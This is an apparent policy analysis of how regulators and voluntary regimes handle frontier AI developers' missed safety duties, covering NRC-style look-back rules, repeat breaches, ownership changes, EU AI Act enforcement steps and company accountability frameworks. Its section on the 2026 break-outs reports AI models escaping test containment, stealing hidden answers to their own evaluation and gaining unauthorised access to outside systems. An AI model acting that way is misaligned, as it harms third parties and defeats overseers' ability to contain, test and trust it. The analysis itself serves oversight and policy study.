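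The NRC considers both a company's record and how it behaved this time. It uses a flowchart mainly for violations outside the colour-coded inspection system described earlier, including those at hospitals and other users of radioactive material. The table shows the usual outcomes under the version the NRC used for many years. Details may have changed since, because the agency updated its enforcement policy on 27 February 2026, according to PRIA's *NRC Polishes Its Nuclear Penalty Guidelines* (2026).

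| Serious violation | Prompt and thorough repair | Poor repair |
|---|---|---|
| First in the look-back period, and not wilful | No penalty | Base penalty |
| Repeat or wilful, and the company found it | No penalty | Base penalty |
| Repeat or wilful, and someone else found it | Base penalty | Twice the base penalty |

Under the NRC's look-back, a company can avoid a penalty for a first violation by fixing the problem well, but for a second it must also have found the problem itself. An AI overseer could adopt this rule almost unchanged for late reports and missing documents. A developer that had already used one cure period would then have to search for its own lapses, because fixing the ones a watchdog found would no longer be enough. The NRC can depart from the usual outcome in unusual cases, and an AI overseer would need the same freedom when a violation causes real harm.

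### How far back to look

A short look-back period gives careless developers a clean record too soon, but a long one counts more accidental lapses against careful developers. The table compares two imaginary developers that each make four frontier releases a year. The careful one has a 5% chance of a reporting lapse in each release, and the careless one has a 20% chance. In this example, lapses are independent and the overseer detects all of them.

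| Look-back | Releases covered | Chance that the careful developer has two or more lapses | Chance that the careless developer has two or more lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4 | 1% | 18% |
| Three years | 12 | 12% | 73% |
| Five years | 20 | 26% | 93% |

Three years is a reasonable compromise in this example. One year would miss most careless developers, while five would put more than a quarter of careful ones in the repeat category. A single lapse is weak evidence of carelessness, since the careful developer has a 46% chance of at least one over three years. The lapse rates are invented, so an overseer should revisit the period once it has real figures.

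The number of releases matters as much as the number of years. A developer that releases one frontier model a year would have only three releases in its look-back period. The overseer could extend the period to cover at least the last six releases, much as the NRC looks back two inspections instead of two years when that covers a longer period. For a developer that releases a model every month, the overseer should compare the number of minor lapses with the number of releases, as Rubinstein's rule does.

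The period should start when the developer completes the repair. If it started at the breach, a developer that delayed the repair for three years would have a clean record as soon as it finished. Starting the period at the repair gives the developer another reason to finish quickly, and OSHA's guidance has a similar effect.

Harrington's model also suggests letting a developer return to normal treatment before the three years end. After a minor breach, this could happen once an outside verifier has confirmed two consecutive frontier releases without a lapse. At four releases a year, that takes about six months, soon enough to motivate even an impatient company. A missing safeguard or a false statement should stay on the record for the full three years, because two clean releases are weak evidence about rare but dangerous failures.

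### Which breaches should go on the record

Cured breaches should count, or a developer could use a new penalty-free cure period for every release. But a cured breach should count for less than an uncured one, or the developer would gain nothing from the repair beyond avoiding the immediate penalty. The overseer could waive the fine for a first breach if the developer cures it, but not for a similar breach within the look-back period. Nasdaq has a similar rule against new compliance plans for recent offenders.

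It is harder to decide how much a self-reported breach should count. Suppose the overseer waives the $1 million fine for a developer that reports itself, but the breach still raises the maximum fine for the next violation from $1 million to $3 million. Let q be the chance that the developer will be fined for another violation during the look-back period. Reporting then has an expected cost of $2 million × q. If the developer stays silent and has a 25% chance of getting caught, its expected cost is 0.25 × ($1 million + $2 million × q). Reporting is cheaper only if q is below about 17%. The developers most likely to commit another breach, whose reports would be most useful, therefore have the strongest reason to stay silent.

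A first self-reported breach should not move a developer into a higher penalty tier. The overseer should still record it and use it to decide what to inspect, since several self-reports with the same cause can reveal a problem that no single report would.

*Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that where deterrence is weak, discounts for self-reporting can increase the harm to society by making misconduct more profitable. A partial discount can still work. Polinsky and Shavell's overview suggests charging a self-reporter slightly less than the expected penalty for staying silent. In this example that would be just under $250,000, which leaves deterrence almost as strong as before. The protection from the higher tier should also end after the first self-report of a given kind. Otherwise a developer could skip the same test for every model and report it each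 time. Ending the protection may tempt a developer to hide a second breach, but closer inspection after the first makes hiding riskier.

The next choice is whether different kinds of breach count together. OSHA counts only similar violations, while the NRC's look-back includes earlier serious violations in any area of the company's work. Counting only similar breaches would let a developer break each of its promises once at the lower penalty. But if every breach counted equally, publishing a web page late could triple the maximum penalty for a missed audit. The Illinois law may allow this, because Levi and colleagues list late documents, missed audits and unreported incidents under the same two penalty tiers.

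It is better to divide breaches by seriousness and cause. Missing evaluations, missing safeguards and false statements can each expose the public to a dangerous model, so a past breach of any of these kinds should count when the developer commits another, even of a different kind. Late paperwork should normally count only if the developer is late with paperwork again, unless the breaches have the same cause. For example, if managers rushed one launch and published its report late, then rushed the next and skipped a test, the late report should count because it was an early sign of the rushing that led to the skipped test.

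One event should also count only once in a developer's record. A developer that misses one transparency report could break the California, New York and Illinois laws on the same day, but it has failed only once. Each state can still seek its own penalty, but none should treat the other two cases as proof of a pattern.

A past breach should raise a penalty only if the developer has admitted it or an overseer has found it in a ruling that the developer had a chance to contest. Errors are especially harmful when a record is permanent. Cason and Gangadharan note that a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave, can in theory sharply reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes mistake compliant firms for violators, every firm eventually ends up in that group.

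### A record with very few entries

Even a well-designed record will contain little for some time. New York's tiers cannot apply before 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties begin in 2028. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The year's most prominent incident, OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, may not add to the record either. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover it, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers a mistake. California's lawsuit over the hack relies on other laws.

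The public may also be unable to tell which developers have a record of noncompliance. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but only with anonymised and combined information. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. This protects security details and trade secrets, but it also means customers can't see that one company was responsible for, say, four of the year's five incidents. A public list of breaches, without the technical details, would let customers check a developer's record.

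There are only about a dozen developers, too few for any formula to reliably separate bad management from bad luck. After two lapses, an overseer should therefore investigate why they happened before deciding whether to raise the penalty. It can learn more from audits, near misses and internal test records than from a count of penalties. Because this discretion leaves room for favouritism, the overseer should publish its reasons and ask the same questions of every developer.

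An overseer should consider promises that a developer broke before the laws took effect when investigating the developer, but not when setting a penalty. xAI's framework was 102 days late in 2025, when the deadline was voluntary. An overseer could reasonably check xAI's next framework early because of that delay. But treating the delay as a first violation would punish the company under a law that did not yet apply.

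### When a developer changes owners

xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, which raises the question of whose record its breaches now belong to. SB 53 does not answer it. The law counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, when it decides whether a developer is "large". But its duties fall on the "person" that trained the model or started training it, and it has no rule on whether a buyer inherits that person's violations.

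General company law partly determines what happens to a developer's liabilities when it is sold. If a buyer acquires the developer's shares and keeps it as a subsidiary, the developer remains the same legal person and keeps its liabilities. In a full merger, the surviving company normally takes them over. A buyer that purchases only the models and computers usually does not take on the liabilities. A developer with a bad record could use such a sale to start again with the same staff and models.

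A buyer that continues to train or operate a developer's models should therefore inherit the breaches connected with them, whatever form the sale took. In xAI's case, a breach involving Grok would count against the next Grok model but not against SpaceX's rocket business. If the buyer already had an AI business with a clean record, the inherited breaches should count only against the acquired models until the buyer puts both businesses under the same managers and release process. After that, they should count against the whole company.

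Ownership doesn't always show which company past breaches should count against. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and licensed its models without buying the company, so under a rule based on ownership alone, any earlier breaches would have counted only against Inflection. An overseer could instead ask whether most of the team responsible for releases and safety has moved and is continuing the same work.

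Making a buyer inherit a developer's full record of breaches could discourage a careful company from buying a careless one, even when the purchase would make the models safer. The buyer may also discover old breaches only after it gains access to the developer's files. The US Justice Department adopted a policy for a similar problem in 2023. A company that finds crimes at a business it has bought can normally expect to avoid prosecution if it reports them within six months of the purchase and repairs the damage within a year.

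An AI overseer could give buyers the same six months to report old breaches and leave those breaches off the record. A year would be too long to fix a missing safeguard, so the buyer should restrict the model as soon as it finds the problem. The offer should also exclude sales between companies with the same controlling owner. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX before the merger, so he didn't need to buy xAI to find out what it had done.

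## What the EU AI Act does when a provider falls short

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can respond to a missed safety duty in more ways than any US state can. It can question a company, test its model, request repairs, restrict the model in the EU, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. But the AI Act contains no cure period, so a company has no right to a set number of days for repairs, and a prompt repair does not guarantee that it will avoid a fine.

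The duties fall on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The heaviest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Once a provider knows that a model will pass that level, it has two weeks to notify the European Commission, according to the Commission's answers to common questions. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, then oversees the model.

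### Joining, declining or leaving the code

A provider can show that it meets its duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies only to the most advanced models. Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report describing the model's risks and how the company has reduced them, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The code therefore sets a deadline, which the White House pledge did not, but the report goes to the AI Office, not the public.

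Incidents have their own reporting deadlines. If a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, or the signatory reasonably suspects that it did, the signatory must report the incident within two days of becoming aware of it. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to the law firm BCLP.

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

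Signing the code of practice affects how the European Commission supervises a provider more than it affects the provider's obligations. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code. A provider that declines to sign must show its compliance in another way, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider works.

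A signatory can leave the code at any time, but leaving is a poor way to escape a missed commitment. Unlike Anthropic when it dropped its voluntary promise to pause, a provider that left the code would still have a legal duty to evaluate its model and reduce systemic risks. But it could replace one of the code's specific measures with a weaker one and argue that the weaker one was enough, so the AI Office should first check what the provider changed when it left.

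### A year without enforcement

According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the AI Office spent the year before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 helping providers apply the rules, receiving information from them and holding technical compliance dialogues. These dialogues are still its "first tool of choice", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and it keeps its formal powers for cases that dialogue does not resolve. This is close to the persuasion-first approach of Ayres and Braithwaite.

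The European Commission promised extra leniency to signatories that had not put every measure in place immediately after signing. It would treat them as acting in good faith and help them comply fully. Elsewhere it promised only that it would "not necessarily" treat such gaps as broken commitments, so signatories could not be sure how far the leniency went.

*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission expected to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during the year without enforcement. An alert could draw the AI Office's attention to a model but could not force a company to open it to inspection. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed to share it in June 2026, according to The Next Web. A year without enforcement is a fair way to give companies time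 to set up new procedures, but it left the Commission dependent on their goodwill when it had an urgent question about one model.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The European Commission counts every version that a provider builds from the same large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training) as one model, so the later deadline can also cover new releases. For example, if a provider released the first version in June 2025 and an improved version from the same run under a new name in spring 2027, the later deadline would apply to both. The Commission accepts that it may need unpublished details of a model's training to tell whether a release counts as a new model. Customers therefore can't always tell whether the safety duties already cover the model they are using.

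### One provider, step by step

Suppose a signatory releases a new model on 1 March 2027, and its Model Report contains no results for a biological-risk test that the signatory promised in its framework. The table shows the steps that could lead to a fine. The dates are illustrative, and the Commission could skip some steps.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | What leads to the next step | Date in the example |
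|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission | The Commission sets it in each request | The answer is missing or insufficient | Request on 8 March, reply due 22 March |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | The Commission sets a deadline for access but not for the testing | The tests raise serious concern about a systemic risk | Access by 19 April, results on 14 June |
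| Requested measures (Article 93) | The Commission | No period in the Act | The provider does not carry out the measures | Request on 21 June, due 19 July |
| Preliminary findings (Article 101) | The Commission | At least 21 days for the provider to answer | The answer does not change the Commission's view | Findings on 2 August, reply due 23 August |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | Normally within five years of the breach | The provider can challenge the fine in court | Any time after the reply |

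The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any of the first three steps. In this case it would probably begin by asking whether the test results exist. If the provider can send dated records, the case may end there.

If the dialogue fails, the Commission can send a formal request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the request must state its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the provider answers through its lawyers, it remains liable for what they send.

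If a provider's answer is insufficient, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* also allows the Office to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk directly, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office can therefore act when a provider has answered every question but its model still looks dangerous.

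The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, lets the Commission request the model's weights, its source code and the systems that run it, with as much access as the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. This makes it harder for a provider to learn which dangerous questions the testers asked and then block only those. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with the provider or its rivals over at least the previous 12 months.

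If tests of a model raise "serious and substantiated concern", the European Commission can request safeguards under Article 93 of the AI Act. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate models for systemic risk. The Commission therefore has no clear power to order the provider in the example to run the missing test by 1 May. It can test the model itself, ask the provider to restrict the model or seek a fine for breaching Article 55. Most providers would probably agree to run the test during the dialogue to avoid these outcomes,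 but an order would be quicker if a provider refused.

In the example, the deadline for answering the preliminary findings falls 175 days after the release, and the evaluation takes up much of that time. If the provider released models as often as the leading developers recently have, it might have released two or more successors by then. The Commission can respond faster by skipping steps. For instance, it could send preliminary findings without an evaluation if it were already beyond dispute that the test was missing.

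### What flexible deadlines gain and lose

The 21 days for answering preliminary findings protect the provider's right to defend itself. The provider can also use the time to repair the breach, but doing so does not oblige the Commission to drop the fine. The provider's written answer can be at most 50 pages, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

A provider that needs more time can ask for an extension before the deadline expires and explain why. The Commission must then consider whether the reasons are sound and whether the delay would harm its investigation. This applies to any deadline the Commission sets, including one for a new safeguard. The rule resembles the conditions for a fair extension described earlier, except that the Commission does not have to restrict the model during the extra time.

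The implementing regulation guarantees providers a "reasonable" period to fix a submitted file that does not open, contains a virus or has an electronic signature that the Commission cannot verify. A provider that skipped a safety test has no equivalent guarantee.

The Commission sets each deadline separately, so it can allow for the work that remains, whereas Texas and Colorado use a fixed 60-day period. For example, it could allow three days for existing test results and two months for tests that have not yet been run.

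However, a provider cannot tell in advance how long it will have to fix a breach, and two providers with the same breach could receive different deadlines. Outsiders cannot tell when a repair is late, especially if the dialogue is confidential. The Commission could also keep extending a dialogue without breaking any rule, much as supervisors delayed action at Silicon Valley Bank.

The Commission could keep most of the advantages by publishing normal periods for common breaches, such as 14 days for finished documents, and explaining any departure from them. It could also limit how long a dialogue about a missing safeguard can last before it must make a formal request. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers began, according to Agence Europe. With so few people, the office is likely to handle cases with deadlines before those without, which makes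 such limits more useful.

### Closing a case with commitments

During a structured dialogue, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer to add safeguards. If the Commission accepts, it can make the promise legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is the closest the Act comes to a cure, since the provider repairs the problem and the case ends without a fine. It covers only measures that reduce a systemic risk, so a provider could not use it for a late copyright document.

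The Commission has not had time to build a record of such decisions under the AI Act, but it has accepted binding commitments under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on large online platforms. The TikTok Lite case is the closest parallel to a skipped safety test. In April 2024 TikTok launched the app in France and Spain with a programme that rewarded people for activities such as watching videos. The DSA required TikTok to assess the programme's risks before launch. On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to provide the assessment, and TikTok missed the deadline.

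On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. On 5 August, 105 days after the proceedings began, the Commission accepted binding commitments to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with a similar one. The threat of suspension worked much faster than the legal process and protected the public from the programme while that process continued.

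TikTok could easily withdraw a small feature, and anyone could check whether it had gone. An AI company would find it much harder to withdraw its main model, so the Commission's case against the online marketplace AliExpress is probably a better guide to complicated repairs. The Commission opened proceedings on 14 March 2024 and fifteen months later, on 18 June 2025, accepted binding commitments on matters such as how AliExpress detects illegal products and handles complaints. On the same day, it issued preliminary findings that AliExpress had failed to assess and reduce some risks properly. An AI provider could similarly settle one part of a case, such as weak monitoring, while the Commission continued to investigate another, such as a skipped test.

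Neither set of commitments came with a fine or a final ruling that the company had broken the law in that part of the case. This makes companies more willing to settle, but it leaves an overseer with little to count as a prior breach if the same company later commits a similar one. As part of the deal, the Commission could ask a provider to admit the basic facts, even if the provider does not accept that they are a violation.

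The AI Act is weaker than the Digital Services Act (DSA) when a provider breaches a binding commitment. Under the DSA, the breach is itself a ground for a fine of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover. The AI Act does not list such a breach as a ground for a fine. The Commission can instead reopen the case under the implementing regulation and pursue the original infringement. It could also argue that a binding commitment counts as a measure requested under Article 93, because failing to comply with such a measure is a listed ground, but the provider could dispute this because it offered the commitment itself.

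The power to reopen is still valuable. The Commission can reopen a case if the requested measures turn out not to work, if it closed the case based on misleading or incomplete information, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. If a provider installed live monitoring, got the case closed and later weakened the monitoring to save computing power, the Commission could reopen the case without having to start again.

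### Stopping a model before proceedings begin

The Commission needs to open formal proceedings only to impose a fine. It can request information, test a model or ask for its withdrawal without them. It can also order interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. To do so, it needs a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence appears to show a breach, even though the Commission has not yet fully investigated.

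This threshold is much lower than the "imminent catastrophic risk" in the US FRONTIER Act. The Commission could order interim measures against a model that had helped criminals steal medical records, without having to predict dozens of deaths. But unlike the US bill, the implementing regulation sets no expiry date for these orders and provides no expedited hearing. To end an order, a provider would have to ask the Commission to lift it or go to court.

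A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures, which neither Article 93 nor Article 101 of the AI Act mentions. The Act authorises the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fines, and a company could argue that a power to keep a model off the market is neither. The Commission's best reply is that Article 93 already lets it ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, so the implementing regulation only sets out how to use a similar power urgently. Until a court decides, the Commission would be safer using Article 93 alongside an interim order.

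### What determines the fine

The European Commission's *Article 101* lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules, failing to provide correct and complete information, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access for an evaluation. In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

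Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover for all four grounds, including refusing information or access, for which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a maximum of 1%. The higher maximum makes it riskier for a company to hide a dangerous test result. With a lower one, the company might accept the smaller fine to keep the Commission from finding a violation that could cost it more. Lawfare notes that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

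Even so, 3% of annual turnover is only about 11 days of a company's total revenue. In the earlier example, an untested model brought in 15% of its developer's daily revenue. The maximum fine would cancel out 73 days of the model's earnings, less than half of the 175 days in that example. If only a quarter of the earnings came from the EU, the fine would cancel out 292 days of EU earnings, so skipping a test to reach that market alone would be less attractive. Using the previous year's turnover also favours fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is about 1% of its current revenue.

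The Commission must consider the "nature, gravity and duration" of the infringement when it sets the fine. A provider therefore has some reason to repair a breach quickly, since each further week could increase the fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally grow with each day of delay, but it sets no rate for them, so a provider that misses a deadline cannot calculate how much another week of delay will cost.

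Article 101 does not mention repetition, so the maximum fine for a provider's third skipped evaluation is the same as for its first. New York and Illinois raise the maximum for later violations. The Commission could still treat a repeated breach as more serious, as it does in competition cases, where its 2006 guidelines allow it to increase the basic amount of a fine by up to 100% for each earlier infringement. Publishing similar guidelines for AI would give providers a clearer warning, and these could include the limits on similar breaches and accidental lapses discussed earlier.

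Article 101, which covers fines for providers of general-purpose AI models, does not promise a lower fine to a provider that reports its own infringement. The Act's separate list of factors for fining companies over AI systems includes whether the company reported the infringement itself and what it did to reduce the harm. A provider of a general-purpose model has to rely on the broader requirement that fines be proportionate, so it has little reason to report a skipped test that nobody else knows about.

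When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account a provider's binding commitments and those it made in the code. The Act does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. It would make sense to reduce the fine for a provider that followed the code in good faith but misread an unclear duty. A provider that signed the code to get lighter supervision and then ignored it should get no reduction. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

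The Commission normally has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If the provider in the example ended its breach on 19 July 2027, the Commission would have until July 2032 to fine it. A new request in 2031 would extend the deadline into 2036. The final limit would be July 2037, or later if a court case had paused the limitation period.

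### The break-outs of 2026

The Commission's first major cases began before it had the power to enforce the Act. In the July attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. According to The Next Web, they were trying to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. An Anthropic model also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations' systems. On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

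The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within weeks, and by 26 August it had sent them to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). It did not name the recipients. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it had not asked every provider because it had already held close dialogue with some.

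On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on models escaping human control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already given it documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Virkkunen said the AI Office's requests to providers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

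The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had therefore not publicly gone beyond the first formal step in either case.

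OpenAI moved its frontier training offline about two weeks before Euronews reported the investigation. The early talks may have encouraged this, but OpenAI also had its own reasons to prevent another escape. If the Commission requests a repair, it will need to test the new containment rather than the one that failed in July.

The companies may argue that the Act did not apply to the incidents. It excludes models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach the market. Legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can act, because both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

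The exclusion covers only work before a model's release, so it applies most clearly to an experimental model that no customer ever used, and much less clearly to a model that was already available in the EU. The European Commission also counts some internal use as a release, including use that is essential to a service for customers in the EU or that affects the rights of people there. A company that accidentally attacks another firm during a test does not obviously meet either condition, although it might meet the second if personal data was stolen.

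The Commission has a further argument if the experimental model and a released model came from the same pre-training run, because it treats everything a provider builds from that run as one model with one lifecycle. An escape in the laboratory would then be evidence about a product already on the market, and the provider would have to consider it when assessing that product's risks. This argument fits the purpose of the safety duties well, since a model that attacks other companies in testing may also do so when a customer uses it. But it relies on the Commission's own interpretation, and a court could decide that the Act's exclusion for research takes priority.

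The attack on Hugging Face came before the Commission could impose fines, so OpenAI could also argue that the Commission can punish only a failure that continued after 2 August. To answer this, the Commission would need evidence from August onwards, such as records showing that OpenAI kept a model on the market without properly reassessing its risks after the attack.

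## Voluntary regimes that have no regulator behind them

Many safety promises go further than any law requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, as are the commitments companies made at the AI Seoul Summit. If a developer misses such a commitment, no regulator can fine it, so someone else has to notice the lapse, demand an explanation and impose consequences.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six existing ways of governing AI and judges the voluntary commitments of frontier developers to be the weakest design. Rost includes them because they currently govern the most capable systems. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, Rost divides accountability into three parts: outsiders can see what a company does, a competent body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Companies now provide some of this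 visibility themselves.

### How companies handle their own breaches

All twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey include some accountability arrangement, but these differ widely. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board that investigates reports of noncompliance and prepares a response plan. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promises its directors a quarterly report on how it is carrying out its policy. xAI says only that it "may" hold a post-mortem after a dangerous event. None of the passages METR quotes sets a deadline for fixing a breach.

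The table compares the three leading developers. Google DeepMind's column uses the wording METR recorded from version 3.0 of the company's framework. The company published version 3.1 in April 2026, according to *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The summary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this version adds a governance section.

| Question | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
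|---|---|---|---|
| Where can staff report a breach? | To the officer in charge of the policy or to an executive who does not report to that officer | Through the company's general channel for raising concerns | METR quotes no channel |
| When do directors hear of it? | Every quarter, or promptly if the company confirms a material safety risk | No set time | Governance bodies review a yearly assessment of whether the company followed the framework |
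| What must the company do? | Take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" | The same, plus a remediation plan for breaches of the EU code | It "may" update its tests, thresholds or safeguards |
| Does the public find out? | The company "may" announce a confirmed material risk | No promise to announce breaches | No promise to announce breaches |
| Does an outsider check compliance? | Yes, about once a year, on procedure only | No regular check | METR quotes no regular check |

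Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed procedure. Staff can report anonymously, and if a report concerns the officer in charge, at least one recipient must be a director. The company must investigate promptly and record what it finds. Directors receive quarterly updates even on reports that Anthropic could not substantiate, which makes it harder for managers to hide a complaint by dismissing it. But at the recent pace of releases, a quarterly update can arrive after the next model has been released.

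The earlier version of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, promised that the company would "periodically release information on internal reports of potential instances of non-compliance". The current version makes public notice optional, even when Anthropic has confirmed both the breach and a material risk. Anthropic's new risk reports, due every three to six months, partly make up for this because they must cover notable departures from the safeguards it has described and missed goals in its safety roadmap. A skipped procedural step might not count as either.

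The reporting channel is also narrow. AIWI notes that Anthropic's separate policy on reporting noncompliance covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy but not violations of law or other misconduct. But the channel appears to be open to research partners and outside evaluators, who may notice that a test was skipped when most employees would not.

OpenAI comes closest to promising a cure. Its Frontier Governance Framework provides for an assessment at least once every 12 months. If the company finds that it has not followed the EU's code of practice, it will "draft and implement a remediation plan". OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing the plan and does not promise to publish it. The promise does not cover California's law, although the same document serves as OpenAI's framework there.

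OpenAI was rewriting its older Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Constantin. A month later, it disclosed six new safety incidents and began rolling out a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These disclosures are more useful to outsiders than a promise to investigate, but OpenAI decided what to disclose and when.

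### No referee in Seoul or at the Frontier Model Forum

The Seoul commitments contain no procedure for a company that falls short. Signatories promised to maintain internal accountability and give staff the resources to meet the commitments, but the text names no body to receive complaints, decide whether a company has complied or set a new deadline. Companies that reported on their progress wrote the reports themselves. OpenAI (2025), for example, published an update on its progress three days before the Paris summit, saying it "remains committed" to what it had promised.

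The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, requires members to build frontier models and show a strong commitment to safety. Its published membership criteria do not set out steps for dealing with a member that later breaks a promise. Although the Forum seems a natural choice to judge missed commitments, the role would be awkward because its members fund it and compete with one another. Expelling a careless developer could also leave that developer less informed about dangers to everyone, because members share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

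### Who else can apply pressure

Without a referee, pressure has to come from people who deal with the developer for other reasons.

| Pressure | Who applies it | What the developer loses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Watchdogs, journalists or a registrar | Reputation with customers, staff and officials | Enough people caring about the lapse |
| Loss of membership or status | An industry body | A mark of good standing and access to shared information | Members being willing to punish one of their own |
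| Purchasing conditions | Large customers, including governments | Contracts | Buyers having an acceptable alternative |
| Insurance terms | Insurers | Cheaper cover, or any cover | The developer needing the insurance |
| Investor pressure | Shareholders and lenders | Cheaper capital or management's freedom to act | Investors having votes or money to withhold |

Public notice takes almost no resources to apply, but it had uneven results in the AI cases described earlier. It is also less effective when every competitor has similar lapses, because disappointed customers have no better company to switch to.

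Industry bodies that do not enforce their rules have a poor record of improving their members' conduct. US chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, in India, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in 2000, when it had no explicit sanctions for poor performers. Membership gave weak performers a better image, but members were not reducing their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies, and may have been reducing them more slowly.

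Purchasing conditions have worked better where buyers bound themselves to act together. After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed an accord on factory safety. Engineers inspected about 1,600 factories and gave each one a list of repairs with deadlines, and the brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to cooperate. Many repairs were late, but by 2020 the factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections.

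The brands had much more bargaining power than the factories. But most customers of a leading AI developer are far smaller than the developer, and switching models may mean rebuilding their software. Governments and large cloud companies are better placed to insist on conditions. A contract could require the developer to deliver a safety report by the release date and let the buyer withhold payment until it does. At least that buyer could then enforce the developer's voluntary promise.

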